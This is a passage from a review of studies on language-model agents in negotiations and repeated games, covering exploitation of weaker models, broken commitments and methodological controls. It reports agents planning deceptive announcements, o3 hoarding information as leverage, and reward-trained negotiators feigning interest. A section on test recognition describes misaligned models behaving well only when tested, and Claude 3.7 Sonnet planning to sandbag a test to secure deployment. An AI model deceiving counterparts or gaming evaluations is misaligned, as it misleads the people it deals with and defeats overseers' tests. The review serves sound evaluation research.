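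Asking for tough bargaining made little difference. Sellers who told their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the remaining advantage was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less, and aggressive sellers weren't more likely to sell. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request. But participants chose their own instructions, so this part of the study was not a randomised experiment.

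The participants were volunteers from one company, trading mostly cheap goods with colleagues, and some wanted their agents to be nice. A market between competing firms could produce larger or smaller gaps. The agents also chose whom to trade with, and Anthropic notes that if Opus was better at finding promising deals, the price estimates may overstate its bargaining skill. Most importantly, the better prices don't show that Opus intended to exploit weaker models, because an Opus agent that bargained the same way with everyone could have produced these results.

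Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the idea under tighter control. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, and their agents then traded the books. The employees also ranked ten books, so the experimenters could score how well each agent had served its owner. Anthropic then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did.

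### Deals worse than no deal

Project Deal compared two models from one company, while *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* ran a tournament with five models from three companies. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which gave 25 pairings. Each pairing bargained over the same 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the products, some price would have suited both sides. For the other 200, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would lose money for at least one of them.

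Agents made binding offers through a separate command, so the experimenters never had to guess whether a price mentioned in a message was an offer. Each agent's prompt included its price limit, bargaining advice and a strict rule against accepting a loss.

| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Sales at a loss, when no price suited both |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 0% |
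| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 1.9% |

These are averages over all five opponents. Sellers generally did better than buyers, probably because they named the first price.

OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, took much more from weaker opponents than from itself. As a seller, it got 67.7% of the surplus from a copy of itself and 88.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash. As a buyer, it got 32.3% from its copy and 61.8% from DeepSeek-V3. It opened at about three times its minimum price, while other sellers opened at about twice theirs, then came down quickly enough to close 95.6% of possible sales. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a buyer, gave up two-thirds of its remaining room in each round but still had the lowest completion rate of any buyer, at 86.4%. It did worst on the cheapest products,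 where it kept 17% of the surplus, compared with 30% on the most expensive.

The sales at a loss are more worrying, because the seller would have been better off walking away. When o3 was the buyer and no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 23 of 200 negotiations (11.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 19 of 200 (9.5%). The averages in the table imply that neither seller accepted a loss in its 800 negotiations with the other four buyers. When o3 sold to itself, it never accepted a loss.

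So the two sellers could follow the rule, and broke it only under pressure from o3. o3 may not have intended to make them lose money, since it didn't know their minimum prices, and an aggressive buyer would make the same low offers to a seller who could afford them. All five models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

### Differences between tiers and between companies

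In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, weaker models lost money even without a stronger opponent. A seller who paid $30 to produce each unit bargained with a buyer who could resell it for $60. They had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. Both sides again had instructions to reject any deal that would lose them money.

The researchers first had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate against copies of themselves. At least one side accepted a loss in 19.2% of negotiations between models in the weakest tier, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier. Nearly all of these deals came from two older models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o mini (36.2% of its negotiations) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). In 109 of the 138 cases that the researchers classified, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could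 expect to earn, and in the other 29 the seller accepted less than its costs. A program that checked whether each contract was profitable would catch both mistakes.

They also paired GPT-5.2 with its smaller relative GPT-5-mini in both roles. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 41.9% |

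GPT-5.2 took 14.4 percentage points more from GPT-5-mini than from a copy of itself when it was the buyer, but only 2.7 points more when it was the seller. Testing it only as a seller could therefore miss most of the effect. Measuring efficiency would not have revealed the effect either, because pairs of different models created about as much total surplus as pairs of the same model.

The researchers attribute GPT-5.2's success as a seller to holding out. It took 2.46 rounds on average to reach a deal with a GPT-5-mini buyer, compared with 2.03 when the roles were reversed. But two copies of GPT-5.2 took 2.68 rounds, so it did not hold out longer against the weaker model than against an equal.

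General capability was a poor predictor of which model would win when models from different companies played each other. Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, reached nearly the maximum joint profit when it played itself, but it was a weak seller. As the buyer, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 79.0% of the surplus from Qwen3-Max, compared with 53.9% from a copy of itself, which fits the definition of exploiting. But Qwen3-Max gave away even more to its own copy, which took 91.4%, so its losses as a seller did not depend on a rival finding a weakness.

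In this study, the prompt gave each side its own discount factor, and these affected the buyer's share more than the choice of model did. In the pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share was about 67% when the buyer was more patient and about 26% when the seller was. Changing the model moved that share by at most about 17 points. Project Deal's agents gained nothing measurable from being told to bargain aggressively. An agent may respond more to information about how much it loses by waiting than to advice about tone, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

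### Knowing what an opponent wants

To deliberately take advantage of a weak model, a strong one would have to learn something about its opponent and then use what it learned. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* suggests these are separate abilities. In its main experiment, two copies of an open-weight Qwen model negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers rescaled each side's result so that 0 was no better than walking away and 1 was ideal.

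| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer benefited. The seller did worse by a margin small enough to be chance, but the list clearly did not help the seller.

The sellers' private reasoning showed they had understood the list, but they tended to offer the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. Sellers who gave way on the model of car or its interior, for instance, didn't get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

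A test for deliberate exploitation can't rely on an agent's private reasoning alone. An agent may write that its opponent is desperate for a quick sale and still fail to profit from it, while an agent that opens with an extreme price may do very well against a weak opponent without having noticed anything about it. However, these results come from matched pairs of older models, and a stronger model might make better use of the same information.

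### Promises in mixed groups

The experiments so far had two sides. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tested groups of five agents, with each group playing one of six games for ten rounds. The agents ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. In some groups all five agents ran the same model, and in others one or two ran a different model from the rest.

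In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a non-binding public announcement of what it would do, and then chose its action. Shi and colleagues counted a commitment as broken if the action differed from the announcement. They called the deception premeditated if the agent had privately planned the action it took but announced a different one. Comparing these records is clearer than asking another model to judge whether a message is honest. However, the prompt asked the agents to plan an action and an announcement as separate items, which may have suggested to them that the two could differ.

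Every model's honesty varied from game to game. Claude never broke a commitment in a game where the group's reward depended on the lowest effort by any member, but it broke 61.9% of them in a game where someone had to volunteer for an unrewarded task. GPT-5.2 broke between 15.3% and 96.7% of its commitments, depending on the game. In the games where agents broke commitments most often, they had usually planned to do so.

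The largest harm from mixing models came in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person who eats it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. A diner who orders the expensive dish instead of the cheap one gets $5 more in value and adds $6 to the bill, but pays only $1.20 of that. The diner therefore gains $3.80 whatever the others order, while the other four together pay $4.80 more. Each diner nets $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only $2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

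Groups of five GPT-5.2 or five Claude agents ordered the expensive dish and earned about $2 each, while Llama groups earned $2.99 each. Llama broke 98.4% of its commitments in this game, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left everyone better off.

| Single agent, announcing first | Its average payoff | Average payoff of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Llama among GPT-5.2 agents | $0.82 | $2.37 |
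| Llama among Claude agents | $0.02 | $2.62 |
| GPT-5.2 among Llama agents | $4.15 | $2.60 |
| Claude among Llama agents | $5.99 | $1.95 |
| Claude among GPT-5.2 agents | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Shi and colleagues attribute Llama's losses to its taking announcements as commitments and cooperating, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as empty talk. But by their own figures, false promises can't be the main reason. When a lone Llama agent announced first, it lost more to Claude agents than to GPT-5.2 agents, even though the Claude agents misstated their plans only 14% of the time and the GPT-5.2 agents did so 79% of the time.

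The payoffs point to a simpler explanation, which is that the GPT-5.2 and Claude majorities ordered the expensive dish in almost every round with Llama, just as they did among themselves. Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude, subsidising the others each time. The majorities profited from this without having to change their behaviour. They also couldn't have been greedier toward Llama, because they already took as much as the game allowed from their own copies.

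In another game, the weaker model did better. Each agent chose whether to go to a bar or stay home. Those who went each gained $10 if fewer than half the group attended and lost $5 otherwise, while those who stayed home got nothing. A lone Llama agent that announced first averaged −$0.35 against four Claude agents, who averaged −$1.57. The Claude agents probably did worse because they more often went when the bar was too full. In the same position, Llama also finished ahead of four GPT-5.2 agents.

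The bar game shows that a payoff gap alone does not establish exploitation. A lone Claude agent among four Llamas averaged $7.40, while the Llamas got almost nothing because they usually stayed at home. But Llamas averaged almost nothing without Claude too, so its presence barely lowered their payoff. In the Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, Llama's payoff fell from $2.99 among its copies to $0.82 or less in mixed groups.

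Shi and colleagues also report a reversal in the Diner's Dilemma, where two Llama agents earned $2.85 more on average than the three GPT-5.2 agents in their group. This result is doubtful because, with these payoffs, the GPT-5.2 agents would have had to order the cheap dish about 90% of the time, and they almost never did so with a single Llama agent that announced first. Some other results for groups with two minority agents make more sense if the models' labels are swapped, so a labelling error is possible.

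### Three explanations for a payoff gap

When one model earns more than another, it may be the better player, making the same strong offers to everyone. It may be deliberately exploiting the other's weakness, demanding more when its opponent shows signs of confusion or hurry. Or the weaker model may be making errors that would cost it money against any opponent.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Test |
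|---|---|---|
| Better play | The stronger model makes similar offers to every opponent | Compare its opening prices and concessions across opponents |
| Deliberate targeting | The stronger model demands more after seeing signs of weakness | Repeat the same opponent offers, changing only the signs of weakness |
| The weaker side's errors | The weaker model also loses money against a copy of itself | Block loss-making deals with a program and see whether the gap closes |

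Errors are the best-documented of the three. GPT-4o mini signed losing contracts with a copy of itself, and Qwen3-Max gave most of the surplus to its copy. Llama's cheap orders are harder to classify, because they lose money among GPT-5.2 agents but make everyone better off among other Llamas.

There is also some evidence that stronger models do better because they play better in general, not because they target weaker opponents. In the negotiations that Zhang and colleagues ran against programmed opponents, bargaining style varied two to eight times as much between agents as it did across six types of opponent. Agents also took a smaller share when an opponent's messages gave clues to its temperament, whereas successful targeting would have increased their share. However, the opponents differed in temperament and urgency, not in reasoning ability.

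None of these experiments demonstrates deliberate targeting, but most of them couldn't have detected it. Project Deal's prices are compatible with all three explanations. Anthropic could test for targeting there by giving an Opus seller the same series of offers twice, once with messages written by Opus and once with messages written by Haiku. A higher price in the second case would mean that Opus was responding to signs of a weaker opponent. Experimenters could then edit the seller's private notes, as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents, to see whether its remarks about the buyer affect its price.

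Two of the explanations probably both apply to GPT-4.1's sales at a loss to o3. GPT-4.1 made an error by breaking a rule it had been given, but it did so only against one unusually tough buyer. Replacing o3 with a script that repeated its offers word for word, whatever the seller said, would help to separate the two explanations. If GPT-4.1 still sold at a loss, tough offers alone would be enough to cause the error, and o3 would not need to have recognised a weak opponent.

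## Why models change their play for reasons outside the game's payoffs

The cover story, the number of past rounds shown in the prompt, or an instruction to reason before answering can change how a model plays, even if the payoffs, the opponent's strategy and the number of rounds in the game stay the same. A tester who doesn't control for these can mistake an effect of the set-up for a lasting tendency to cooperate or exploit.

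### Cover stories and messages

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) gave four small open-weight models the same payoffs under six cover stories: a neutral interaction, two competing firms, two companies negotiating environmental policy, two friends, two colleagues and two nations. Each match lasted ten rounds, and players chose A or B in each round. In half the matches, they also exchanged one short message before each move. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to a move. Lorè and Heydari had compared framing with game structure in earlier work.

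The researchers measured how often a player switched between A and B from one round to the next. Across the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related games, players switched 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Messages clearly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and cover story, and clearly increased it in five, all with stories about friends or colleagues. A tester who used only the neutral story could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong for other settings. But the stories also differed in their stated goals. The firms were told to maximise profit and the friends to maximise their personal satisfaction, so either the setting or the goal could explain the difference.

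Without messages, 80% of the Qwen 2.5 7B players in the Prisoner's Dilemma switched moves after every round, a pattern that can't be seen in the model's average cooperation rate of 43.7%. Random choice doesn't explain this, because a player who chooses at random with the same probabilities each round switches at most half the time on average. Reciprocity doesn't explain it either. In the two games where Lorè and colleagues checked, most of the alternating pairs both chose A and then both chose B, which two tit-for-tat players never do. The models may simply have avoided repeating their last answer, but the researchers did not test this.

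To test whether the content of the messages mattered, Lorè and colleagues took recorded matches, replaced the latest message with four unrelated statements, such as "The sky is blue," and recalculated the probability of each move. The table shows the change in expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no message.

| Text shown before the move | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
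| The partner's real message | −12.9 | −4.4 |
| Unrelated text | −7.4 | −4.8 |
| The same unrelated text, labelled as the partner's message | +8.2 | +0.5 |

Remarks about the sky steadied Falcon's play about as much as a real message did. For Qwen, both the content of the message and its apparent sender mattered. Without the sky remarks as a control, readers would have attributed the whole effect to communication.

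Messages also raised the cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 58.6% to 82.1%. But the cooperative option was always labeled A, and messages raised the choice of A by 18 to 23 points in all four games. A stronger preference for the letter A could also explain the increase, and only swapping the labels could rule that out.

### How much history the prompt contains

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that showing models more past rounds often makes cooperation harder, even though a longer record gives them more information about their opponent and tit-for-tat requires remembering only one round. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time, and were shown between 0 and 80 past rounds. With the study's payoffs, the chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation was again 50%, so cooperation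 made sense whenever the players could remember anything.

The model that changed most in the Prisoner's Dilemma was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model.

| Past rounds shown | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 85.4% | 36.2% |
| 10 | 58.9% | 23.4% |
| 20 | 71.4% | 16.7% |
| 40 | 30.5% | 12.3% |
| 80 | 25.3% | 20.6% |

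Google's Gemma-3-12B, by contrast, cooperated 100% of the time at every history length from one round up. Without reasoning, it also cooperated in 99.9% of rounds when it saw no history at all. A player without memory can't reciprocate or punish, so Gemma's cooperation looks more like a fixed response than a strategy, and it doesn't show that the model handled long histories well. When the model had to reason first, still with no history, it cooperated in only 2.7% of rounds.

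Most of the evidence for the "curse" comes from games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated when they saw at least one past round. Cooperation declined only for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B, with Mistral-7B falling to 85.3% with reasoning and eighty remembered rounds. In a public goods game, however, the larger GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate fell from 72.5% with one remembered round to 4.0% with eighty. Across all four games, Liu and colleagues count declines in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game.

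One explanation is that a long record keeps old conflicts in the prompt. If a player defects once in round 10, a prompt showing only the last two rounds no longer includes that defection by round 13, but a prompt showing the last eighty still includes it in round 90. The opponent's retaliation also stays in the record, and defections accumulate.

The researchers tested whether the length of the prompt was reducing cooperation, using a trust game in which both players could see eighty past rounds. They replaced 78 of the rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, keeping the prompt the same length. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so length was not the main problem. The control shows that the models respond to recorded defections, which is sensible in itself, since any reciprocating player would cooperate more after reading a friendlier history. Cooperation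 suffers because the models give old defections so much weight.

Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. The model then cooperated in 100% of rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even with a history of eighty rounds. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning rather than the move, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

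Explicit reasoning sometimes makes the decline worse, as they suggest, but not always. With eighty rounds in the trust game, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. But in the public goods game, reasoning raised Gemma's cooperation from 0% to 53%. Some of the results without reasoning also look suspect. Gemma's cooperation in the public goods game was 0% with two remembered rounds, 79.2% with three and 0% with five. Several other models show a similar jump at three rounds, to values close to their results with reasoning, so the results with and without reasoning may have been mixed up there.

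The eight-round and ten-round matches common in this field can't reveal an effect that takes dozens of rounds to build up. An agent that passes such a test may behave differently toward a supplier it has dealt with eighty times.

### Playing from memory

The Prisoner's Dilemma is so common in textbooks that a model may recall how people usually play it instead of working out a move from the payoffs. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that models do recall their play this way. Level-k theory sorts players by how many steps they reason ahead. In one of Teo's two games, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player might pick 50. A level-1 player expects that and picks 33.3, a level-2 player picks 22.2, and so on down to the equilibrium of zero. People's guesses spread over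 several levels and average about 37.

Teo tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in six sizes. Each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.44 almost every time, whatever the sampling temperature. That number is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, a step in the standard textbook proof that the game's equilibrium is zero. The match is consistent with the model recalling the number from its training data, but doesn't prove that it did.

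His other game was a ten-round public goods game. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens, then give an average of 0.91 fewer tokens each round as they see others holding back. Average contributions rose slightly for models of every size. When Teo told the largest model directly what others had contributed, it reacted about as strongly as people do. It also gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But when the prompt announced the last round, it still contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature. Teo concludes that the model recognises the type of game and picks a matching level of cooperation, but doesn't adjust it as the game goes on.

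Inattention would also explain these results. A model that had never seen a public goods game might ignore the round number too. The results also come from a single-author working draft that tested small, older models from one family. Stronger models do react to the last round, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Affonso's tournament.

Changing the payoffs is a better test, and the data from Lorè and colleagues allow a simple version of it. They built all four games from the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and left out the games' names. Whatever the other player does, the option that earns more in a single round is B in the Prisoner's Dilemma and A in a game called Harmony. A player who reads the payoffs should therefore almost always choose A in Harmony.

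| Model, without messages | Chose A in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Chose A in Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.7% | 50.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48.3% | 53.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.8% | 93.1% |

Qwen and Granite hardly reacted to the change, even though choosing B in Harmony hurts both players. Their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma are therefore very weak evidence of how they weigh their own interests against a partner's. Gemma and Falcon did respond.

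Frontier models can adapt to an opponent as well as recall a standard answer. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, play 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 15 scripted opponents. A player who follows the textbook advice to choose each option a third of the time wins only a third of rounds. To win more, a player has to discover the opponent's pattern during the match. The frontier models won more often than people had against the same opponents. The researchers then searched for short computer programs that predicted each player's moves, and the best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more elaborate model of its opponent than the best one for people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a program may not match what happens inside the language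 model, but the win rates are evidence of adaptation either way.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a tester could raise the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2 and leave the other payoffs unchanged. The threshold for sustaining cooperation would rise from one-half to two-thirds by the formula given earlier. If the chance of another round is 60%, two self-interested players can keep cooperating in the original game but not in the altered one. The two prompts would differ in only one number, so an agent that plays from memory would probably treat them alike.

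### Unable or unwilling

An agent can look kind because it doesn't realise that defecting would earn it more, or stubborn because it has lost track of a negotiation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) separated what an agent can do from what it chooses to do. In their experiment, ten copies of a model held different pieces of information and needed each other's pieces to complete tasks. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

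The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the agents mainly had to answer them, so a poor result suggested they were unwilling to answer. When software answered all the requests, the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work, so a poor result suggested they were unable to do this. The percentages are shares of the 204 tasks.

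| Model | Normal game | Requests automated (tests helping) | Answers automated (tests ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

The columns other than the normal game suggest that Gemini 2.5 Flash was more willing to help than o3-mini but bad at the task, although it seems less cooperative when judged by the normal game alone. GPT-4.1-mini did poorly at both helping and the task.

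OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of a capable model that didn't help. In 39.3% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. It called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nothing could be bought or sold in the game.

The diagnosis is weaker for o3-mini, which answered 94.6% of requests in the normal game. Automating the requests should have helped an agent that answered so many of them, yet the group's output fell by two-thirds. The model may have struggled with the volume, since the software asked every holder for every missing piece in every round. This objection matters less for o3, which answered only 60.1% of requests even in the normal game.

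A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output. Explicit rules, including one to send information to whoever asked for it, raised its output by 83% without any reward. Some of o3's withholding may therefore have come from how it read a vague instruction to cooperate. Yadav and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, but their method would work with newer ones.

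Anthropic's frontier models never defected against a constant cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They may not have known that their partner would never retaliate, or how much they could gain by defecting. A tester could tell the agent both that its partner never retaliates and how many points each plan would earn. If the agent still cooperated, the tester could rule out ignorance as the reason.

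### Moves that software can't read

A program has to turn each reply into a move, and some replies don't contain one. In the tests by Arumugam and colleagues, this happened in 3 to 9% of rounds, depending on the game and model. If these failures are independent, an eight-round match has a 22 to 53% chance of containing at least one.

A single misread move can change a whole match. Suppose a tit-for-tat agent plays eight rounds against grim trigger, and the software records the agent's unreadable first reply as a defection. In the record, this looks like an unprovoked attack. The agent gets 5 points in that round and 0 in the next, when it cooperates but grim trigger retaliates. Both then defect until the end, and the agent finishes with 11 points instead of the 24 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

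Arumugam and colleagues added the model's own reasoning to the prompt, asked for its final action, and took the valid action to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than using a fixed default. This always produces a move and takes the reasoning into account. The move may still differ from what the model would have chosen, because ordinary moves, unlike this forced choice, involve some random sampling.

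Lorè and colleagues had far fewer failures, in 39 of 19,200 matches. They excluded those matches, then repeated the analysis with each unreadable move counted as B, and none of their 96 comparisons gained or lost statistical significance. This kind of check matters much more when failures occur in up to 9% of rounds.

### When the model recognises the test

All tests rely on an agent behaving similarly after deployment. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, show how much depends on this assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is misaligned, and a misaligned model would misbehave at random in 1% of tasks. If the model passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000, because a misaligned model would almost certainly have misbehaved at least once. But a misaligned model that recognises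 tests and behaves well in them passes every time, just as an aligned one does, so the chance that the model is misaligned stays at 50% however many tests it passes.

A model that can't tell a test from a real task has to take a risk. Suppose it faces one test followed by one real task, and gains only if it behaves well in the test and misbehaves in the real task. If it misbehaves with the same probability $p$ in both, it succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is never more than one-quarter. If it can tell them apart, it always succeeds. It can do this without conscious deceit. Kovařík and colleagues compare this behavior with that of the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

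Bare matrix games are probably among the easiest tests to recognise, because the prompt contains just two lettered options, a few payoffs and a list of past rounds, with no client or real task. Cover stories can also be thin disguises. In all six used by Lorè and colleagues, the prompt states that the player's performance or outcomes will be evaluated only by points.

How a model will play when it recognizes that it is being tested is hard to predict. It might be considerate because it expects someone to grade its conduct, or ruthless because it assumes that no real person can lose anything. The defection rate could therefore overstate the danger as easily as understate it. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an example from outside these games, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a biology test after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers,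 then reasoned that the test might really be of its ethics and submitted correct ones.

A more realistic story makes a test harder to recognise, but it also changes the social setting, which can itself affect play. To separate these effects, a tester could keep the story fixed and vary only a sentence about whether the outcome is real. The model may not believe that sentence, so the tester should also check its reasoning for remarks about being tested. Even this check can miss cases, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Agents that trade real goods, as in Anthropic's Project Deal, have less reason to suspect a test, but experimenters can't calculate the best move in those trades.

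### Controls for a credible study

- Use several cover stories with the same stated goal, and swap the option labels in half the matches.
- Publish the moves round by round, since an average can't distinguish alternation from indecision.
- If agents can send messages, include a condition with unrelated text of similar length.
- Report how many past rounds the prompt contains, and compare a short history with a long one.
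- Change a payoff so that the best strategy changes while the prompt stays almost the same.
- Check separately that the agent understands the rules and can work out which move earns more.
- Count unreadable replies, and report the results both without those matches and with each possible move filled in.
- Vary whether the prompt describes the outcome as real, with everything else unchanged.

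## Training agents to play these games more safely

Developers can train an agent for a game by rewarding it only for the points it earns, but the agent may then learn tactics that nobody wanted. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) found an early example in *Deal or No Deal?*. They collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls, and trained small neural networks to imitate those people. They then trained one network to raise its own score in negotiations with a fixed copy of the imitator.

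Some of the resulting negotiators pretended to want items that were worthless to them, then gave up those items as a supposed concession. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and the people in the data had generally been honest.

| Training | Agent's score v practice partner's | Agent's score v people's | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 v 5.5 | 4.7 v 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Imitation, then reward | 7.1 v 4.2 | 4.3 v 5.0 | 67.3% |
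| The same, with planning ahead | 8.3 v 4.2 | 4.6 v 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reward training made the agent much better at beating the imitator it practiced against but slightly worse against people. The agent tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked on the imitator, but people often walked away, even though that left them with nothing. The version in the last row, which simulated possible continuations before each message, outscored people but closed even fewer deals.

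Language models show similar problems. Piche and colleagues trained several open-weight models to maximise their own payoffs against copies of themselves, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about splitting items. All the models ended up playing greedily. In one game, the agents told each other honestly how much they valued the coins, and then each claimed every coin. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a buyer and a seller together for profit, the outcomes favoured the seller and created less total value than those of untrained agents.

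### Imitation, then reinforcement

Arumugam and colleagues designed SEPO to prevent this by subtracting its three safety penalties from the agent's payoff. Training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates scripted strategies, using 4,000 to 8,000 examples per game. Each example contains the game so far, a short explanation filled in from a template, and a move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 33% of the examples come from tit-for-tat, 27% from constant defection and 22% from grim trigger, so most come from strategies that answer a defection with a defection.

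The second stage uses reinforcement learning, specifically Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model plays the same opponent several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $R_r$ with the group's average:

$$A_r = \frac{R_r - \bar{R}}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $A_r$ depends only on differences between those rewards. Training makes the moves in an attempt more likely if $A_r$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

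### A penalty that cancels out

Suppose two attempts earn payoffs of 3 and 5. Their average is 4, so they deviate from it by −1 and +1. If both receive a penalty of 2, their rewards fall to 1 and 3 and their average to 2, but the deviations are still −1 and +1, and the standard deviation is also unchanged. A penalty that is the same for every attempt in the group therefore has no effect on what the model learns, however large it is.

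Arumugam and colleagues explain this problem but claim to avoid it by comparing attempts round by round instead of over whole matches. They argue that the penalty no longer cancels because payoffs differ between rounds. But each round's comparison is still between attempts that all have the same penalty, so it still cancels. The table shows two attempts against tit-for-tat, one that always cooperates and one that always defects.

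| Round | Payoff of cooperating attempt | Payoff of defecting attempt | Deviations without a penalty | Deviations with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |

The printed algorithm calculates the penalty once for each training opponent and subtracts the same number from every attempt in every round, so its safety terms do not affect learning.

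The table also shows a second problem. In the printed algorithm, the credit for a move depends only on that round's payoff. The first-round defection counts as a good move because it earns 5 instead of 3, while the points lost to retaliation count against the moves in later rounds. Over eight rounds, the defecting attempt would earn 12 points and the cooperating one 24, but training would still encourage the opening defection.

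Elsewhere, the paper's text describes a different procedure, in which each attempt gets its own exploitability figure from fresh games against aggressive opponents. The penalty would then vary within the group and no longer cancel exactly, but on average it would add noise without pushing the model toward safer play. All the attempts come from the same model, so their figures differ only by luck in the extra games. The printed algorithm adjusts only the moves made against the training opponents, which are unrelated to that luck. To teach the model to resist exploitation, the algorithm would also have to adjust the model's moves against the aggressive opponents.

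Arumugam and colleagues support their round-by-round method with a side experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Exploitability stayed at 0.33 ± 0.02 with whole-match comparison and reached 0.312 ± 0.011 with round-by-round comparison. The difference is smaller than the margin of error on the first figure. Even a clear difference could come entirely from the change in how moves get credit, not from the penalty.

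The code used for training may differ from the algorithm printed in the paper. The abstract says the code is released, but a later section says it will be released upon publication. The paper also credits SEPO with results "unreachable by reward-only RL", but it compares only the untrained model, the model after imitation and the model after SEPO, with no reward-only run. Repeating the training with all three penalty weights set to zero would show whether the penalties made the agents safer.

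### Results in ten model–game pairs

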